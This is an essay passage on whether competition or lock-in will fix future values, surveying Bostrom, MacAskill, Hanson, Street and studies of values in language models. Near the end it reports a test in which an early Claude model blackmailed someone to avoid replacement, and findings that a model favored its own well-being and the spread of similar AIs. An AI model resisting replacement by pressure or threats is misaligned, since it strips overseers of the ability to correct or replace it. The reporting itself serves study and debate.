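Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes could make mutations negligible, but he does not think preventing unwanted variants would be enough. The original population would already include people eager to copy themselves, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. Faithful copying would even help them, because it would prevent changes of mind that could otherwise stop the fast copiers from displacing the opera lovers in the earlier example. New variants would also appear as minds grew up, met new ideas or added abilities. Preventing that might require a ban on personal experiments and social reorganization, which would produce what he calls a "fossilized world".

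Bostrom's alternative is to change which values help a mind multiply. The opera lovers fell behind because they spent an eleventh of their income on opera. If a government taxed away the same fraction of the fast copiers' income, both groups would double every 11 days and their shares of the population would stop changing. If it gave the money to the opera lovers, their share would grow. The tax alone would bring the covariance in the Price equation to zero, even though the minds would still differ and could still change their views.

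Bostrom argues that without a subsidy, opera lovers could fail to fund their own survival and disappear. A million people could all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that one contribution would make almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

The tax fails if a rival country doesn't have one. Suppose two countries start with equal populations. The first uses the tax to keep its mix of opera lovers and fast copiers stable, and its population doubles every 11 days. The second consists of untaxed fast copiers and doubles every 10. After two years, the first country has about 1% of the world's population. The tax has stopped selection among minds within that country, but selection among countries has replaced it. A country that saw this coming might drop the tax before it fell behind.

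Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people everywhere enforced. He thinks it could leave most people's lives alone and allow many experiments, as long as it could intervene when an experiment threatened its basic rules.

### Assadi's three conditions

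A singleton may not be the only way to stop selection from changing values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a past example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi lists three conditions that could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

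A world government could impose Bostrom's tax everywhere. It might form by agreement or by conquest, and Assadi thinks uneven growth could make conquest possible. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure looks too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer rivals that have nuclear weapons. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition would resume with most of the Earth's habitable future still to come.

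Strong coordination would require all the powers to keep to an agreement without a ruler above them. People sometimes manage this on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and did the monitoring themselves. Countries could agree on a copying tax in the same way. But in the example, a country that cheated would double in size relative to the others every 110 days, so the others would have to catch it quickly.

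Assadi considers several ways to make promises more reliable. Countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke the agreement, or they could jointly build robots to enforce it. The robots would be hard to trust because their software could contain hidden flaws. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers had to hide a flaw in innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

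If defense is easy enough, territories could keep their values without coordinating with each other. The people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because farmers could not reach them. Star systems might be just as hard to conquer, and their owners could then live by inefficient values indefinitely. But secure borders only stop competition between territories. Minds inside each territory could still copy themselves at different rates, so each territory would need its own tax or limit on copying.

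Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Its probability is then at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If these are 50%, 60% and 70%, the minimum is 21%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. The formula gives limited support for that, since someone who thinks each condition has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail gets a minimum of 0.8%. The true probability could be much higher, though, because a world government could exist and do nothing about selection.

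### Immortality, designed minds and space

MacAskill expects AI to make lasting control possible fairly soon after it matches human abilities, perhaps within a few years or decades. One reason is that a ruler could become immortal. If Stalin had been able to upload himself, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and they would never have died of old age.

Ending old age might matter less for ordinary dictators. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. But they also cite Caplan's argument that leaders' deaths were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

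Rulers could also design the next generation to love the regime. These citizens would never rebel, so nobody would need to spy on them. People might even fix their own values. A believer could make their faith unshakeable and add a desire to keep it that way.

Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent if star systems are easy to defend. According to MacAskill, the Sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A race to claim them could therefore begin early, and if whoever reached a star system first could keep it, the winners might own nearly everything from then on. Groups that cared most about expansion would tend to claim the most, so the race would select for their values, and lock-in would then preserve those values.

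A regime does not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If every period lasted only 10 years, its chance of surviving 10,230 years would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on whether the government can use each period of control to secure a longer one.

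### Communities that shut out change

Lock-in could also happen in small groups. Parents who want to protect a religious way of life today have to check books and films, find suitable teachers and live near like-minded families, and many of their children leave anyway. AI could make isolation much easier. It could write exciting novels that never contradict the group's beliefs, teach advanced science with the unwelcome parts left out, and monitor everything the children read. If people no longer needed to work, the children would also lose less by staying. If elders stopped aging, they could go on enforcing the rules they made for a thousand years.

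Parents might have good reasons to want this, because AI could also flood the outside world with highly engaging media, personalized scams and propaganda. A devout parent may also care much more about the faith than about open inquiry, though some people hope that everyone would choose to examine their beliefs if they could.

Such communities would fix their members' values but strengthen selection between groups. The religious group in the earlier example kept 80% of its children in the faith and reached 48% of the population in four generations. If AI helped it keep 99% of them, it would reach 76% in the same time, and its long-run share would rise from about 74% to 99%.

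### Hanson's objections and the replies

Hanson doubts that anyone could get enough control to fix values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality is not enough. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Lock-in would require a power that keeps its own values stable and takes over the world. Hanson thinks such a power could arise only through "foom", in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers this unlikely.

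In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, replies to an earlier version of Hanson's critique. He agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But he suggests that if AI speeds up research enough, a lead of a few months could be worth several centuries of progress at today's pace, and the leader could take over even if no single machine suddenly jumps ahead. The major powers might also divide up the galaxy by treaty. Karnofsky is far from confident in any of this.

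Control over a population could be expensive as well. Finnveden and his co-authors consider giving every person a human-level AI as a full-time guard. They estimate that hardware comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so guards for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At that rate, the annual cost would fall to between $2 trillion and $117 trillion after ten years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

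Hanson points out in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that rebels could speak indirectly to evade shallow mind reading, and that some enforcers might be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. This objection is strong against a regime with human enforcers, but weaker against one whose guards are AI systems with tested loyalties, if such systems are possible.

Even a successful world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson observes that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes also grow more complicated, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. Whole industries and ecosystems keep improving because new members replace the old, but a world government would have nothing to replace it.

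The standard reply to Hanson's comparison with software rot is that an institution could keep restoring its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. That would work best in a world that hardly changes. Software rots mostly because people keep adding features and adapting it to new machines and customers, so a regime that wants to keep up with new technology can't avoid rot just by restoring old copies. The comparison is therefore most convincing for a government that tries to lock in its values while it keeps growing.

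Finnveden and his co-authors accept that aliens could end a lock-in, and Hanson expects any civilization from Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. But by then, selection on values would have been stopped for about 40 million human generations, which is longer than animals have existed.

Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* both argue that time favors lock-in, because an open society can become locked in at any time and would then stay that way. If an open society has a 0.1% chance of lock-in each year, and lock-in never ends, the chance that it happens is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. If locked-in societies instead had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, the world would be locked in only about 9% of the time. The dispute over whether locked-in societies break down therefore matters more than the dispute over how likely a takeover is in any given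 year.

Hanson fears both that a world government would decay and that it would last. In *World Government*, he says that one without outside threats could preserve itself even if it did harm. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he distinguishes these cases by how competent the government is. He thinks a world government of any present type would probably collapse. He has long promoted futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them, but he concedes that a world futarchy might work too well. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it could block all rivals while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction.

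### The price of ending selection

Some methods of stopping selection would also stop people from correcting their moral mistakes. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas take their place. If moral progress works the same way, immortal rulers and children designed to agree with their parents would end it. For example, slaveholders with this technology could have made sure that their grandchildren approved of slavery.

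A world government would have less reason to improve because it would have no rivals to learn from. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its officials could forbid all change without having to work out which changes threatened them.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord propose that humanity work out its values in a "long reflection" before fixing them. People would first make extinction very unlikely, then spend centuries or longer debating what matters before taking irreversible steps such as settling space. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that during this period societies could compete by argument and by attracting migrants, but not through birth rates, economic growth or military strength.

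Hanson goes further in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), arguing that ordinary small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so a government that prevented them for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

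*For A Deep Reflection* defends a more modest version, in which people should postpone any decision that will affect the universe for billions of years until better decision-makers are available. It adds that superintelligent AI may help people reflect well. Waiting is sensible for a few very large decisions, such as who gets to own other galaxies, but this doesn't answer Hanson's objection to halting all irreversible change.

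*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the disagreement to a difference in values. On this account, Hanson does not aim for a future that is good by present human standards, so he minds evolution less than his critics do. But someone who wants to keep human values also has reason to fear a reflection that never ends, since those values include curiosity and a wish to try new things.

How much capacity for moral change a society loses by ending selection depends a great deal on the method. Exact copying and stored judges fix what each mind passes on, so they block persuasion along with drift. Bostrom's tax only evens out how fast different minds multiply, so they can still persuade one another. In the American surveys, people changing their minds shifted views on same-sex marriage far more than differences in family size did. If that is typical, a society could end selection through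 births and copying and keep most of its capacity for moral change.

Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest institutions that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. MacAskill accepts that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. The institutions would still need enough power to stop anyone from multiplying faster than the rules allowed, and those who held that power could abuse it.

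Letting minds persuade one another freely would also leave one kind of selection in place. Some ideas spread because they are catchy or flattering, whether or not they are true, and they could do so even if every mind made the same number of copies of itself. Stopping this would require limits on what minds could say to one another.

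## Whether evolved values would outlast the process that made them

If all selection stopped tomorrow, people would still want what their inherited genes dispose them to want. How long those evolved values lasted would then depend on how people copied and edited their own minds, and on which values machines learned from people.

### Sugar and contraception

Natural selection favored whatever led to more descendants, yet few people want descendants above everything else. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why. A creature could care only about its inclusive genetic fitness, which is the success of its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. It would eat because it knew that starving would leave it childless. It would give up candy as soon as candy reduced its fitness, and it would have no reason to use condoms.

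Evolution did not produce animals whose one explicit goal is to reproduce, because rewards guided behavior long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't work out that the sugar it eats in autumn will become the fat that keeps it alive until it mates in spring. It eats an apple because the apple tastes good, and in the past animals with that taste left more young. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already liked. Selection changes what exists a little at a time, so it could not replace all those likings with one explicit goal.

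Couples who use contraception still enjoy sex because the brain's reward for sex doesn't depend on whether conception is possible. Yudkowsky suspects that after perhaps a billion more years of selection, intelligent creatures might care only about reproduction. Ending selection would protect present values from that change.

### Copied brains and chosen edits

Uploading is the most direct way for evolved values to persist. A faithful emulation of a woman who loves chocolate will love chocolate too, even though the emulation has no body to feed. Contraception loosened the link between sex and reproduction, and uploading would cut the links between many desires and their biological functions while leaving the desires in place. Some desires might still fade. Hunger, for example, depends partly on hormones from the gut, so engineers would have to decide whether to simulate them.

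People who edit themselves will choose changes based on the preferences they already have. A father who could double his concentration by giving up his love for his daughter would refuse because he loves her. Parents who choose a child's temperament also rely on their evolved tastes. This protects the values people would miss, but not the ones they dislike in themselves, such as the drives Moravec resented.

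### What language models learn from people

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by humans, and developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Both steps could pass on human values, even though a model has never had to eat, mate or raise young. Researchers who study a model's preferences usually use "preference" to mean only a tendency to choose some things over others, which need not involve feeling.

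Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions to identify the pattern of internal activity that went with each. When researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, it tended to choose the one that activated patterns for pleasant emotions. When they artificially strengthened such a pattern while the model read an option, it favored that option more. The patterns came from training the model to predict text, and later training changed how they activated.

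Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the closest match between models' values and people's in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with each answer expressing a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The average rates at which ten models chose each value correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 Americans, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a standard questionnaire about values, the correlation was 0.91. But any two models agreed almost perfectly on the Reddit questions, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A world of such models might therefore keep humanity's average priorities but lose nearly all of the disagreement between people.

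Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a larger gap. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 acts were, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and compared their ratings with those Americans gave in an earlier survey. The models ranked kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but took disloyalty less seriously. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the human average. They put less weight on loyalty and authority, and more on care, fairness and liberty.

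Human approval may filter which values pass to AI models. People may prize loyalty to their own family or country, but they have little reason to reward an assistant for loyalty to somebody else's. Kirgis suggests that loyalty also tends to conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in other dilemmas they had a stronger preference for inaction. After comparing models with and without chatbot training, Cheung and colleagues concluded that the training was the likely source of the biases they found.

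Models also pick up habits that few people would defend. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure money. If they instead receive $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put six questions about preferences, including this one, to models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the newer Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback is part of the reason. But the training text alone may be enough, since models copy human biases even when the text describes them as biases, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026).

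Even preferences about mating can carry over to a language model. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a model favored looks when the person choosing a date was a man and financial success when the person was a woman. The model does not choose partners for itself, so it was presumably repeating what people write about dating.

Language models seem to reproduce other human motives poorly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. The people received no extra pay for learning recipes, yet they explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. If curiosity is one of the values worth keeping, these models would not preserve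 it well.

Some of the models' preferences have no obvious source. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. When free to write anything, they produced contemplative essays in 336 of 400 cases, and they nearly always preferred questions that invited that kind of writing. A dislike of dull work sounds human, and people often complain about such work in writing, but Wang and colleagues had no human comparison group and could not test the models as they were before chatbot training.

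*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It also reports that models moderately favored outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. That result is preliminary, but such a preference would be closer to a desire for evolutionary fitness than most human motives are.

It is unclear how reliable these comparisons are. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and Shiller (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion and leisure time, among other things, and found coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change depending on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Wang and colleagues found more consistent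 preferences in more capable models, so this problem may be shrinking.

Developers can also overwrite what a model has inherited. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested avoided risk, but that further training could give a model whatever attitude to risk the researchers chose. Human values in AI may therefore last only as long as developers want to keep them.

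### Limits that technology removes

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) argues that evolved values could not survive without the limits they evolved under. Fish that move into dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years, because eyes are useful only where there is light. Sotala thinks human nature depends on its surroundings in the same way. Today, people have separate minds and fairly fixed desires, and nobody can copy the best workers. Technology could remove all of these limits, and minds would then diversify into forms nobody today would recognize as human.

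He compares this to one of Spiegelman's experiments, in which a virus's RNA no longer had to make a protein coat and shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations. But the RNA shrank because shorter strands were copied faster, so the comparison applies only while selection continues. If selection has stopped, people who lose their love of music would not displace those who keep it.

Sotala's point about temptation applies even without competition. Someone has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less strange, so they edit it again. Suppose a woman's concern for her children makes her anxious, and each edit removes 5% of the concern that remains. She would hardly notice any single edit, but after 45 of them she would have a tenth of her original concern. She would probably stop early if she compared each proposed edit with how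 she felt at the start, but she might never stop if she compared it only with how she felt that day.

Even then, evolution would influence her. Her wish to feel better is as much a product of evolution as her love for her children, which it has displaced. One reader replied to Sotala that life is often hard and that our successors might be better than we are. That raises the question of what standard anyone could use to compare us with them.

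### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Realists about value believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, even after full reflection. If they are right, a person deciding which evolved values to keep could ask which ones are correct. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution makes realism hard to defend.

Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, mostly indirectly. It acted on basic tendencies, such as an animal's urge to feed its young, and those tendencies then influenced people's considered judgments, such as the judgment that parents owe their own children special care. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

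Realists then have to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, some of our judgments might be true by luck, but most would probably be false. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Realists could instead say that selection favored ancestors who could recognize truths about value. This is a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. People who felt they had reason to protect their children left more descendants because more of their children survived. That explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct, so it doesn't need any independent truths about value.

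Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies by considering what follows if a claim about value is true and what follows if it is false. The claim could be, for example, that pain is bad. If pain is bad, selection led people to a true belief, even though it made animals avoid pain only because injured animals left fewer young. If pain isn't bad, people are seriously wrong about value, and the skeptical conclusion that Street calls far-fetched is correct. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. That may be right, but nobody can tell which case they are in without relying on their judgment about pain, which evolution influenced.

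Other realists challenge different steps of Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolved moral attitudes tracked moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common reply that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Critics who make this reply find it absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

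### Judging evolved values by evolved values

People can reflect on their values and reject some of them, and Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But reflection involves judging some values by others. If all the original values are suspect, she argues, this is like sorting contaminated material with contaminated tools. The ability to edit oneself would speed up the process, but people would still be relying on suspect values to decide what to change.

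A self-editing mind could give itself a value no ancestor had, such as a love of prime numbers, and judge everything else by it. But it would choose that value for some reason, perhaps curiosity, which itself evolved. Choosing values at random would give it a standpoint that evolution did not shape, but no reason to trust that standpoint. Logic and facts can show that two values conflict, but not which one to give up. An AI adviser that had learned about value from human writing would not be independent of evolution either. Intelligent lions with the same editing technology might decide that killing cubs fitted well with their other values, and keep the urge to do it.

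So there is probably no standpoint that is both free of evolution's influence and worth trusting. This is a serious problem for realists, because people might edit themselves for a million years without getting any closer to the truth. Street thinks antirealists avoid this problem because they hold that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. Yudkowsky observes that people find a universe full of efficient replicators dull because they evolved a taste for novelty and complexity, and he asks, "So what?" That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an evolved origin discredits a value, but it doesn't help someone whose evolved values conflict.

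### Deleting jealousy

Suppose a woman checks her husband's phone at night out of jealousy, hates herself for it, and has an implant that can remove the jealousy. Even if jealousy helped her ancestors reproduce, that gives her no reason to keep it, because she already has all the children she wants. The fact that jealousy evolved is no reason to remove it either, since her love for her husband also evolved.

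The implant would remove what Street calls a basic tendency. The woman could still judge that her husband should not deceive her, because she also cares about honesty. If she only wants to recognize a betrayal and object to it, she may not need to feel jealous. If she thinks feeling jealous is part of loving him, she would lose something she values by deleting it.

She would also need to know what else would change. Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the pattern for calm made blackmail less common, but weakening the pattern for nervousness made it more common, so removing an unpleasant emotion does not always have the same effect as adding a pleasant one. Human brains differ greatly from language models, but jealousy may also have useful effects,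 such as leading her to fight for a marriage she would otherwise neglect.

A woman deciding whether to give up her jealousy could try a month without it, but by the end she would no longer be jealous and might see nothing to miss. If she decides beforehand, the fear that her husband will leave if she stops watching him may sway her. Her choice would be easiest to defend if she wanted to be rid of jealousy even when she felt it most strongly, and did not want it back after the trial.

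If she preferred to stay as she was both times, evolution could not settle the choice. She would have to decide whether peace of mind matters more to her than being someone who feels jealousy. Many people in her position would probably never decide and would keep the default, staying jealous if they had to ask for the edit and leaving jealousy off if their implants came that way.
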